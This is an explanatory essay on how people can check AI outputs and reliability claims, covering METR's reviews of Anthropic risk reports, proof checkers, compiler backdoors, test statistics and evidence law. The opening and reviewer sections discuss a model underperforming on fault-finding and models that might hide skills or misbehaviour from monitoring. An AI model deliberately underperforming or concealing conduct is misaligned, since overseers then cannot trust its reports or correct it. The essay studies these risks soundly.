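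A developer who relies on AI-written safety work therefore can't assume that the model did its best. This is especially a problem when the model's job is to find faults, because a careless search and a safe system can both produce a short list. If a reviewer finds six faults when it could have found ten, the report looks better than it should, and readers can't tell from the list that four are missing. OpenAI discovered the gap by comparing performance on matched tasks. Reading one piece of work might not have shown that the model could have done better.

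### Outside reviewers

In its August report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the company had called the risk very low in February. METR reviewed the new rating in October.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that the rating was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They relied less on Anthropic's safeguards or its success in giving the models good values, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

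A model might be safe because it wouldn't cause a catastrophe or because it couldn't. Evidence that it wouldn't cause one comes largely from what it says and how it behaves in tests, and training and test awareness can distort both. Evidence that it lacks the ability is sturdier in one way, because a model can't fake a skill it doesn't have. But a model can hide a skill, and the drop in GPT-6 Astra's performance shows that low scores don't always reflect a lack of ability. Developers who argue that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited also have to make that argument again for each stronger model.

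Anthropic's argument also depends heavily on its models' capabilities. Its first claim is that they are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the company's oversight. If that is right, serious misbehaviour would probably have shown up by now, and the fact that Anthropic hasn't seen any is good evidence that there is little of it. But if a model could hide what it was doing, Anthropic might have seen no misbehaviour whether or not there was any. Jurkovic and colleagues weren't confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. To the extent that they wouldn't have, a rating of "low" is weak evidence about the actual risk.

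METR describes its review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR says that none of its conclusions changed during the publication process. METR still saw evidence that readers of the public version could not. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

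The independence of such a review depends partly on where the evidence comes from. In September, METR (2026) published a summary of its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1. It ran a few of its own tests over ten business days but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. This kind of review can catch bad reasoning, but it would probably miss a mistake in the scores.

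METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, and it came closer to disagreeing with the company. It accepted that catastrophic risks from the models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

Readers can't fully check that judgement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. An outside expert who saw it might therefore have read it differently.

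Cotra, who works at METR, argues that reviewers should publish as much of their evidence as they can so other scientists can judge it for themselves. If reviewers gave only a verdict, outsiders would struggle to tell a good investigation from a poor one, and a company could more easily get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. She admits that METR's own reports aren't fully open. When it investigated an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, it described its methods but didn't publish the prompts it had given to AI models. Outside reviewers therefore also rely on AI models for some of their work, though they are freer than a developer to choose one that isn't under review.

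## Outputs that can be checked without trusting their maker

Readers of METR's reviews have to trust METR wherever a company has redacted the evidence. Some outputs can be checked without trusting anyone. Suppose you ask a chatbot to write 8,051 as a product of two smaller whole numbers, and it answers 83 × 97. You can check this by subtracting three 83s (249) from 83 × 100 (8,300), which gives 8,051. The answer is right even if the chatbot picked the numbers at random.

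This check could have exposed a wrong answer from the chatbot, whereas Roxanne's check of her fuel gauge could never have exposed a faulty gauge. If the chatbot had answered 81 × 99, you would have got 8,019 instead of 8,051 and known it was wrong. Checking the answer is also much easier than finding it, since on your own you might have divided 8,051 by 22 smaller primes before 83 worked.

Suppose you ask about 8,053, and the chatbot replies that it has no such factors. The reply is true, but it gives you nothing to multiply. To check it, you would have to divide 8,053 by each of the 24 primes up to 89. Otherwise, you would have to trust the chatbot. How easily you can check an answer therefore depends on what evidence comes with it.

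### Programs that return their evidence

A certifying algorithm returns each answer with a certificate, which is evidence a person or a much simpler program can check. McConnell, Mehlhorn, Näher and Schweitzer set out the theory in *Certifying Algorithms* (2011).

Suppose a couple want to seat their wedding guests at two tables so that nobody sits with someone they have quarrelled with. An ordinary program might only tell them whether this is possible. A certifying program gives them a seating plan if it is. If not, it gives them a ring with an odd number of guests, each of whom has quarrelled with the next, such as Ann with Ben, Ben with Cara, and Cara with Ann. Neighbours in the ring have to sit at different tables, so the tables would have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible with an odd number of guests. Either a plan or an odd ring always exists, and the couple only have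 to compare the one they get with their list of quarrels.

An early version of LEDA, Mehlhorn and Näher's library of standard algorithms, included a faulty test of whether a network can be drawn without any lines crossing. The test answered "no" for a network that can be drawn that way, and it gave users nothing to inspect. Later versions return either a layout without crossings or a part of the network that makes one impossible, so users can check either answer.

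People can safely use even a buggy program of this kind if they check every certificate, because a wrong answer can't come with a valid certificate. The bug may still leave them without an answer.

### A small program that checks long proofs

A mathematical proof is also a certificate, but long proofs are hard for people to check. When Andrew Wiles presented his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, several experts spent two months on it before one of them asked a question that exposed a serious gap. Wiles needed about a year to repair it.

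A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Lean is one of the most popular. Most of its software helps people or AI systems write proofs, and a small part called the kernel checks the finished proofs. *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Subramanian, 2026), describes this as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. To prove that 3 is odd, for example, you must supply a whole number k for which 2k + 1 = 3. The kernel accepts the proof if you supply 1 but rejects it if you supply 2, because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5.

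A long proof contains many small steps, and each must follow by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions or earlier steps, however confidently it is written. In First Proof's June round, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem that didn't exist, and it took an expert to notice. A Lean proof that relied on the same theorem would have failed, because nobody had proved it.

### What the checkers confirmed in three recent cases

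The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches space near each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map is reversible within a small enough region around any point. According to the conjecture, the whole map must then be reversible, so two different inputs never give the same output.

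In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions. He credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's model Claude Fable with work that led to the map. It turns the numbers x, y and z into these three:

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant of this map is −2 everywhere, so by the conjecture it should be reversible. But the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can confirm this by working with fractions. For instance, at the second point the last formula gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Checking the determinant by hand takes longer but needs only routine calculus.

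Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) calls checking the counterexample "an extremely quick verification". Finding the map was harder. The determinant of a map like this could have 1,329 terms that vary from point to point, and all of them had to vanish. That sets far more conditions than there are coefficients to adjust, so Tao thinks brute force would have been very unlikely to find the map.

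In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the map in Isabelle, another proof assistant. They confirmed the determinant and the three points, and extended the counterexample to every higher dimension. They make no claim about two dimensions, where the conjecture remains open.

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete Lean proof of it in 11 days. The proof is 13 million lines of code, far too long for anyone to check by hand, but Lean confirmed that the theorem follows from its three standard axioms. A separate program confirmed that the agents had proved the same statement that appears in Mathlib, the main public library of Lean mathematics.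 Lean lets users write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* adds that no such gaps remain.

The agents also proved 29,500 intermediate theorems, many about advanced concepts that they had to define themselves. Nobody needs to check those definitions to trust the final result, because its statement uses only whole numbers, addition and powers. A bad definition could have made the proof fail, but it couldn't have made a false theorem pass.

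The agents followed a later, simpler version of Wiles's argument, so Lean didn't check his own text. Mathematicians also didn't seriously doubt the theorem beforehand. Kevin Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to formalise the same proof, says in The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. It is mainly interesting as evidence of what AI systems can now formalise.

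Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes security proofs for 123 open-source software libraries. Programmers already tested these libraries by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned the tests into theorems about every possible input up to a certain size, and the kernel of the proof assistant Rocq checked the proofs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs built from the libraries. They establish that each program will finish without a crash, memory error or failed internal check on any input under 64 megabytes, provided that it runs on one type of processor in an environment that behaves like the team's model of it. They don't rule out other bugs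 in the libraries.

### From a correct output to a reliable system

People could conclude from the Fermat proof that it is correct, that Claude can produce proofs like it, and that Claude usually succeeds when it tries. The kernel's check supports the first conclusion. One correct proof is enough to establish the second, if Anthropic has fairly described who did the work. A researcher, Tianyi Peng, occasionally told the agents which parts to do next, so the second conclusion is strictly about Claude with that guidance.

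The third claim is about reliability, and checking a single proof cannot establish it. Anthropic reports that several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together well. The agents succeeded after Peng's team moved them to a platform that recorded which theorems still needed proofs. One success after several failures is compatible with a wide range of success rates.

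A proof can be shown to be correct even if its source is usually wrong. A prize offered in 1908 for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem attracted 621 wrong entries in its first year. If one of them had been right and a proof-checking kernel had identified it, the proof would have been sound, but nobody would have concluded that entrants were usually right.

The library proofs come closer to supporting a success rate, because Anthropic is also publishing the theorems that Claude could not prove. If there are 100 of these, Claude proved 239 out of 339, or about 71%. If there are 2,000, it proved about 11%. Either figure would need to be interpreted with some care, because Claude fixed bugs in some of the libraries before proving anything about them.

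### An unreliable model in a reliable process

For many purposes, a model's own success rate doesn't matter much. Suppose a model proves a typical theorem on one try in twenty, and a kernel rejects every wrong proof. With up to fifty independent tries, you will get a correct proof about 92% of the time. The other 8% of the time you will get no proof, but you will never get a wrong one, even though 95% of the model's tries are wrong. The model and the kernel together are therefore much more reliable than the model alone.

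Google DeepMind built a system on this principle to study the messaging app Signal. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how a person worked with an AI agent to write down the security properties that Signal's code should have. Other agents then searched for proofs without human help, and the system kept a proof only if Lean's kernel accepted it. Nobody has to read the roughly 6.5 million lines of proof they produced, because people have to trust only the 26,000 lines that state the properties and describe how the processor works.

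All this depends on a checker that almost never accepts a wrong answer. Let p be the share of the model's answers that are right and e the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts by mistake. If it accepts every right answer, the probability that an accepted answer is right is:

p / (p + (1 − p)e)

| Share of the model's answers that are right | Checker accepts no wrong answers | Checker accepts 1% of wrong answers | Checker accepts 10% of wrong answers |
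|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 99% | 91% |
| 5% | 100% | 84% | 34% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 9% | 1% |

A checker that is good enough for easy problems can be useless for hard ones. If it accepts 1% of wrong answers and the model is right half the time, nearly every answer it accepts will be right. But if the model is right once in a thousand tries, the checker will accept about ten wrong answers for every right one. Aletheia, DeepMind's mathematics agent, had this trouble with the open Erdős problems, because its checker was another AI that often made mistakes.

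### Whether the theorem says what people meant

A kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the one people had in mind. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that specialises in this kind of verification, give an example in *The proof is in the spec* (2026). Cornish and colleagues tested an AI translator by giving it a deliberate mistake, "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51", to put into Lean. The right answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. The translator declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so Lean would accept a proof of the false answer.

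This kind of error seems to be common. Tolmach and Klaus cite an agent that translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. Lean accepted 89.5% of its statements as properly formed, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original, so about a third of the well-formed statements were not. They also describe researchers who asked Claude for a formal model of how Etcd, a widely used database, keeps its copies in agreement. Claude essentially reproduced a model from the appendix of a well-known paper. The result passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's actual code.

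Reported scores for AI provers can hide the same problem. In *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu argue that pass rates on popular tests do not separate whether a proof is sound, whether its statement matches the original problem, and whether that statement is trivially true.

Mistakes are easier to miss in a longer statement. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line, and any mathematician can see whether it is stated correctly. The trusted part of the Signal project would fill more than 500 pages at fifty lines a page. That is still far shorter than the proofs, and readers can concentrate on whether it says what they want.

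### What lies outside the check

A statement can express exactly what its authors meant and still leave out something users care about. An image library that turned every photograph into a grey square could satisfy all of Claude's no-crash theorems. Ordinary tests leave out more, because they cover only the inputs someone thought to try. For example, Carlini's compiler passed 99% of the tests in most suites but failed on some real projects.

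*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* examines what a proof left out. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a file compression program, and proved that any data under a gigabyte comes back unchanged after compression and decompression. A programmer removed the proofs and had a Claude agent attack the program with more than 105 million test inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, which is impressive because older programs of this kind have had many.

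It did find two bugs elsewhere. One was in the part of lean-zip that opens archives, about which the agents had proved nothing. That part crashed on a 156-byte file that listed an absurdly large size for its contents. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the code that supports Lean programs as they run. The proofs relied on the assumption that the runtime worked, but it could set aside about 23 bytes of memory and then try to read a much larger amount of data into them.

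### A tool that hides its own defect

The checker is also a program, and it could contain a mistake or a deliberate trick. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), the Turing Award lecture by Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, describes how well a tool could hide such a trick.

His example was a C compiler. Programmers usually write such a compiler in C itself, so they need a working copy of it to translate the source code of each new version. Thompson explained how an attacker could exploit this:

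1. The attacker changes the compiler's source code so that, when the compiler translates the Unix login program, it adds a secret password that opens any account. Anyone who reads the compiler's source code can see this change.
2. The attacker adds another change. When the compiler translates its own source code, it now puts both changes into the result.
3. The attacker translates this source code once to make a working compiler, then deletes both changes from the source.

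The source code is now clean, but the working compiler still adds both changes whenever someone uses it to translate that source. Reading the source code won't reveal the trick. Using the compiler to rebuild itself and comparing the copies won't either, because the copies would match whether or not anything was wrong, just as Roxanne's ten readings would have been correct either way.

David A. Wheeler's *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005) describes a practical test for hidden code in a compiler. Suppose you suspect compiler A and have a second compiler, B, preferably from a different maker. You use B to translate A's source code, which gives you a new copy of A. The copy won't be identical to the original, because A and B produce different processor instructions, but it should behave as A's source code specifies. You then use the copy to translate the same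 source code again. If A has no hidden code, the result should match A bit for bit, because both were made from the same source code by compilers that behave the same way. If they differ, and you can rule out harmless causes such as a date stored in the file, then A contains something that its source code doesn't.

Compiler B only has to translate A's source code correctly and not contain the same trick, which is a much weaker requirement than being perfect. In his 2009 doctoral dissertation, Wheeler applied the method to GCC and used it to expose a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler. A match shows that A agrees with its source code, but people still have to read that code to check it for bugs.

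Mathematicians can similarly check a proof with more than one program. Lean has several independently written kernels, and people checked the Jacobian counterexample in both Lean and Isabelle. If the result were false, both programs would have to contain errors that let it through. But a second kernel guards only against faults in the first, since both would accept a valid proof of a badly worded theorem.

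### Work that no procedure can mark

No program can check an essay the way a proof assistant's kernel checks a proof. A program can check whether an essay's sources exist and whether its sums add up, but not whether its argument is wise or its main idea worth having. A forecast about 2060 will eventually prove clearly right or wrong, but too late to help anyone decide whether to trust the forecaster now. A forecaster with a good record on questions about the next three months, such as those on Metaculus, may not do as well on questions about the next thirty years.

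Strategic advice is even harder to check, because its results don't show whether it was good. If a company follows a chatbot's advice to enter a new market and prospers, it might have done even better by staying out. If it fails, the advice may have been sound and the company unlucky.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In their project's first tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. METR found a similar gap, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AI models kept improving quickly at tasks such as coding. But when METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the results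 useful, and the models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

Training probably explains part of the gap. Developers improve models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs and works best where a program can check the result. This makes it easiest to train models on tasks like mathematics and coding, so a success rate from those tasks, even one that counts every failure, will probably overstate how reliable the same model's strategic advice is.

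The size of the gap is uncertain because researchers have to rely on opinion to measure open-ended work. METR's staff may have been too harsh, and other experts might have found some of the tests useful. Newer models may also narrow the gap.

Without a checker, users also lose the benefit of trying again. If a model writes fifty business plans and one is excellent, users still have to work out which one.

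## What independent evidence of reliability requires

Suppose a housing charity is considering a chatbot to answer tenants' legal questions. The developer has sent some excellent sample answers and says the chatbot is right 95% of the time. No program can check whether advice about an eviction notice is right. The charity needs a test that a chatbot as good as the developer claims would probably pass and a worse one would probably fail.

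### Designing the test

The charity first has to state the range of questions. "Housing questions" could mean anything from how to report a broken boiler to whether an unusual lease is valid, and the developer may have measured its 95% on questions like the first. A better range would be the questions that local tenants email to the charity in an ordinary month. The charity should also record the chatbot's version, instructions and tools, since a result may not hold after any of them changes.

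Someone other than the developer should choose the questions, and the chatbot must not have seen them before. Otherwise, the developer could pick questions that the chatbot handles well, or the chatbot could repeat answers from its training. But outsiders can also make a test unrepresentative, as First Proof's organisers did when they dropped every problem that ordinary models had solved. The charity can avoid this by drawing questions at random from new emails.

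The charity should decide what counts as a right answer before anyone sees the chatbot's answers. Otherwise, people who already like the chatbot may be tempted to pass an answer that explains the law correctly but doesn't mention a deadline the tenant is about to miss. The charity should also fix the number of questions in advance, because testers who can stop whenever they like may stop when the score looks good.

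The result has to count every question drawn, including those the chatbot refused to answer or crashed on. If the charity leaves those out, it will learn how good the chatbot's answers are but not how often a tenant gets a good one.

Testers also need to record any human help. If a volunteer rewrites a confusing email before passing it to the chatbot, or asks again after a strange reply, the score may not apply to a tenant who uses the chatbot alone.

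Graders need ground truth, which is the correct answer established without relying on the chatbot. Bovens and Hartmann give the example of testing an archaeological dating technique on objects with dates chiselled into them. The charity could ask two housing solicitors to write answers before they see the chatbot's. Other solicitors could then grade all the answers without knowing who wrote which, so that their opinion of chatbots doesn't affect the marks. The charity can also test the graders by including answers it knows are wrong. If the graders catch eight in ten, an observed error rate of 4% suggests a true rate of about 5%.

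A score is hard to interpret without a comparison. If the chatbot gets 90% right, the charity will want to know whether its volunteers get 80% or 99%. The volunteers should answer the same questions, since different ones might be easier.

Finally, it must be possible for the chatbot to fail the test. The charity can check this by giving the same test to an old chatbot it knows is bad. If that one also scores 95%, the questions are too easy or the graders are too generous. The charity should also say in advance what score would make it reject the new chatbot, or it may find an excuse for any score.

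### How many trials are enough

Suppose the chatbot answers 30 questions and gets them all right. A chatbot with a 10% error rate would do this only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰), so the result is good evidence that the error rate is below 10%. But a chatbot with a 2% error rate would do it 55% of the time, so the result doesn't rule out that rate.

In general, a system with failure rate p gets through n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5%. For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the limit is:

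p ≈ 3/n

Under the statistical rule of three, a charity testing a chatbot needs 300 questions with no errors to support a claim that the chatbot is wrong less than 1% of the time. If it finds one error, it needs about 475 questions in total, and if it finds two, about 630.

Even a chatbot that is wrong 0.5% of the time has a 22% chance of answering 300 questions without an error. So if a chatbot makes an error, its error rate may still be below 1%, but the charity will need to ask more questions to show that.

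A bad system can also do well on a test by luck. A chatbot that is wrong 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of answering 300 questions without an error. If twenty developers each tested such a chatbot once, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one could advertise a perfect score. A full count therefore has to include earlier tests as well as every question in the latest one.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the charity writes ten questions about each of 30 leases. If the chatbot misreads a lease, it may get most of that lease's questions wrong, so the 300 questions tell the charity less than 300 unrelated ones would. Survey statisticians estimate the effective number of trials with this formula:

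effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of questions in each group, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. If ρ is 0, the charity has 300 independent trials. If ρ is 1, the chatbot gets all ten questions about a lease right or all ten wrong, so the charity has only 30 independent trials. If ρ is 0.5, the effective number is about 55, and a perfect score supports only the claim that the error rate is below about 5.5%.

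The charity can't estimate ρ from a perfect score, because it includes no failures that might cluster. It would have to estimate ρ from other tests or choose more varied questions. Bovens and Hartmann similarly assume that the objects in their example are varied enough, coming from different sites and in different styles.

### Rare and severe failures

Testers would need three million trials without a failure to support a claim that a system fails less than once in a million trials. Some failures are even rarer. Anthropic found four serious incidents in about 481 million transcripts, or one in 120 million. Testers sampling at random would need about 360 million trials without a failure to show that a new model's rate was lower, and people would have to read the results carefully enough to notice a failure.

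The trials would also have to resemble real use, including accidents such as misconfiguration. If Anthropic had configured its systems correctly, they could have run indefinitely without producing one of these incidents.

Testers can look for severe failures more efficiently by creating situations that make them likely. If they find one, that proves it can happen. But if they find none, they can't use the rule of three to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate in ordinary use, because their trials aren't a random sample of ordinary use.

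For this reason, people usually need something besides testing to rule out a disaster. The charity could prevent its chatbot from sending anything to a court without a solicitor's approval. A developer could argue that its model isn't capable of a certain kind of harm, which was METR's main reason for accepting Anthropic's low risk rating in October.

### Checkers that make the same mistakes

The charity may not be able to pay solicitors to grade hundreds of answers, so it might use two AI graders from different companies. Suppose each grader misses 10% of wrong answers. If their misses are independent, only 1% of wrong answers will get past both. But if the second grader misses half the wrong answers the first one misses, 5% will get past both.

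Independence here means that when one of two graders misses an error, the other is no more likely than usual to miss it. How often they agree doesn't measure this, because accurate graders will agree nearly all the time even if they never make the same mistake. Researchers therefore have to look at cases where at least one grader is wrong.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers that more than 350 models gave to test questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with similar designs shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and designs were different.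 *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also reports that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

Some of this overlap may come from faulty tests. If the answer key is wrong, two models that give the correct answer will both be marked wrong. The models in these studies are also old, and current ones may share more or fewer errors. The charity could measure the overlap between its own graders by giving both the same set of wrong answers and counting how many each one accepts and how many both accept.

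### When a second checker adds less than a repeat

According to what philosophers call the variety-of-evidence thesis, more varied evidence supports a claim more strongly, other things being equal. A second opinion from a new checker should therefore be better than asking the first one again, but Bovens and Hartmann showed that the thesis has exceptions.

In their model of sources that either know or guess, let r be the probability that each instrument is reliable and a the probability that an unreliable one gives a positive report. Positive reports from two instruments then support a claim more strongly than two from the same instrument only if:

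(1 − a)(1 − r) < 1/2

Suppose two AI reviewers are looking for a security hole. You think the hole has a 50% chance of existing and each reviewer has a 30% chance of being reliable. The first two rows of the table show how likely the hole is to exist if both reviewers report it.

| How an unreliable reviewer behaves | Both reports from one reviewer | One report from each reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a hole at random, half the time | 73% | 78% |
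| Reports a hole at random, one time in ten | 97.8% | 96.5% |
| Has a one in ten chance of being the kind that always reports a hole, and otherwise never does | 84% | 96.5% |

In the second row, a repeat from the same reviewer is slightly better evidence than a new opinion. An unreliable reviewer would rarely report the same hole twice by chance, so the repeat is strong evidence that this reviewer is reliable. You learn less about either of two reviewers when each gives only one report.

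Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected to the assumption that unreliable sources answer at random. He modelled them as biased, meaning that they always give the same report whatever the truth. The last row of the table uses his assumption. A second report from the same reviewer then adds nothing, because a reliable reviewer and a biased one would both repeat their first report. Under this assumption, two fully independent sources are always better than one source asked twice.

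A real AI reviewer is probably somewhere between the two models. It may notice a hole on one reading and miss it on the next, but it will probably repeat some mistakes every time. The more of its mistakes it repeats, the better Claveau's model fits it.

Claveau defended the thesis only partially. Two reviewers may be partly independent, for instance because they learned from some of the same text. He found that a little more independence can then weaken the support for a claim, though in his model this happens only if each source is at least 82% likely to be unreliable. He suggested that the thesis might assume that sources are fairly trustworthy to begin with.

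Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, showed that this suggestion doesn't work either. In one of their examples, a single source looks for two different signs that a hypothesis is true, as an AI auditor might look for two signs of fraud. Suppose each sign appears in 33% of fraudulent firms and 1% of honest ones, and the auditor is 75% likely to be reliable. If it is unreliable, it has a one in three chance of reporting every sign it looks for, and otherwise it reports none.

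If you start with even odds of fraud, one positive report raises the probability to 79%. Asking about the same sign again leaves it there. But if the auditor also reports the other sign, the probability falls to 67%, because even a fraudulent firm has both signs only about one time in nine, which is a reason to suspect that the auditor reports signs whether or not they are present. Claveau and Grenier found a similar result with two separate sources. Two reports of the same sign raised the probability to 85%, while reports of different signs raised it only to 79%.

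A source can also be only partly biased. A drug company's own trial, for example, may lean towards good news but still sometimes report that a drug failed. Osimani and Landes studied such sources in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis* and found that a repeat from the same source can again be better evidence than a report from a new one. This depends on whether a positive report is stronger evidence when it comes from a biased source or from an unbiased source that makes random errors, and not on how likely you thought bias was.

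Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb". In their models, varied evidence helps under most combinations of assumptions, though they warn against treating that proportion as a probability. The charity should normally prefer adding a different grader to using the same one again, especially if the new grader is likely to make different mistakes. But it shouldn't assume that every extra grader makes its conclusion much safer.

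### What courts require

Courts also have to decide whether to rely on machines that nobody can cross-examine. Rule 901(b)(9) of the US Federal Rules of Evidence lets a party authenticate an item by describing the process that made it and showing that the process "produces an accurate result". A literal reading might require only one accurate result, which would make the showing an existence claim, but courts have interpreted the rule more strictly. The Ninth Circuit wrote that someone using the rule to authenticate a Google Earth image would have to establish Google Earth's reliability and accuracy.

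The rule doesn't seem to come up often. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a Texas Law Review essay, found 19 federal opinions that discussed it between January 2020 and April 2026. The party offering the evidence had relied on the rule in only two of them. Nearly all the cases involved devices such as computers, phones and GPS trackers.

Authentication normally means showing that an item is what a party says it is, not that it is correct. For example, the excerpts that the lawyers filed in *Mata* really were ChatGPT's output, but they were false. The law professor Edward Imwinkelried has called for the repeal of Rule 901(b)(9) because it mixes the two questions. The standard for authentication is also low, since a judge only has to decide whether a jury could reasonably find the item authentic.

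Rule 702, which governs expert witnesses, sets a higher standard. The party calling an expert must show that the expert's methods, including any AI the expert used, are more likely than not reliable. The difficulty comes when no expert testifies. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin argues that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

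To close this gap, the federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules proposed a new Rule 707, which it published for comment in August 2025. The rule would have applied the standards of Rule 702 to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert, if that evidence would have counted as expert testimony coming from a person. The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to its *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026).

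Many critics thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that, taken literally, the term would cover a computer printout. The foundation also argued, in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026), that the rule would probably encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. Other critics feared that the rule would make AI evidence without a human expert more common. According to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, the law professor Andrea Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this".

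Some commenters said there was no problem yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said the problem was already occurring, especially in criminal cases. Commenters also disagreed about whether an expert should always be necessary. According to the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), some thought that unbiased validation tests could be enough, or even that AI might one day be "self-validating". If that meant relying on a system's own output as proof of its reliability, it would be Raymond's mistake on the island of knights and fools. But it could be a good reason not to require an expert if it meant that the system returns a certificate anyone can check.

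In May 2026 the committee rewrote the rule to cover "artificial intelligence" instead. The new draft would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The accompanying draft note gives examples such as "convincing validation tests" and objective studies showing a low rate of error. It would have judges consider whether anyone had validated the system in similar circumstances, whether bodies independent of the developer had evaluated it, and whether the other side could access it. These are close to the conditions for the charity's test, though the draft doesn't set a number of trials or a maximum error rate.

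The rule has stalled. The advisory committee decided not to publish the new draft for comment, and Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* notes that its parent committee agreed in June to leave the draft for further study. The advisory committee arranged to discuss it with technical experts in October 2026. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even if officials revive the rule, the Texas Law Review essay estimates that it couldn't take effect before December 2029.

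### A court questions Copilot

A New York court considered an expert's use of AI in *In re Weber* (2024), also called *Matter of Weber*. The beneficiary of a trust complained that the trustee had kept a holiday property on Cat Island instead of selling it and investing the money. The beneficiary's expert, Charles Ranson, calculated the loss and used Microsoft's chatbot Copilot to cross-check his figures. Ranson couldn't remember what he had asked Copilot, and he didn't know what sources it had used or how it worked.

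The court itself asked Copilot, on three computers, what $250,000 invested in a particular Vanguard fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth in January 2021. The answers were $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000. The judge accepted that the differences weren't large, but thought that any difference called Copilot's reliability into question.

The experiment was a fair test of consistency, but it didn't show how accurate the answers were. Figures that differ by 0.3% might be close enough for some purposes. The court could have tested accuracy by calculating the correct value from the fund's published returns and comparing it with Copilot's answers.

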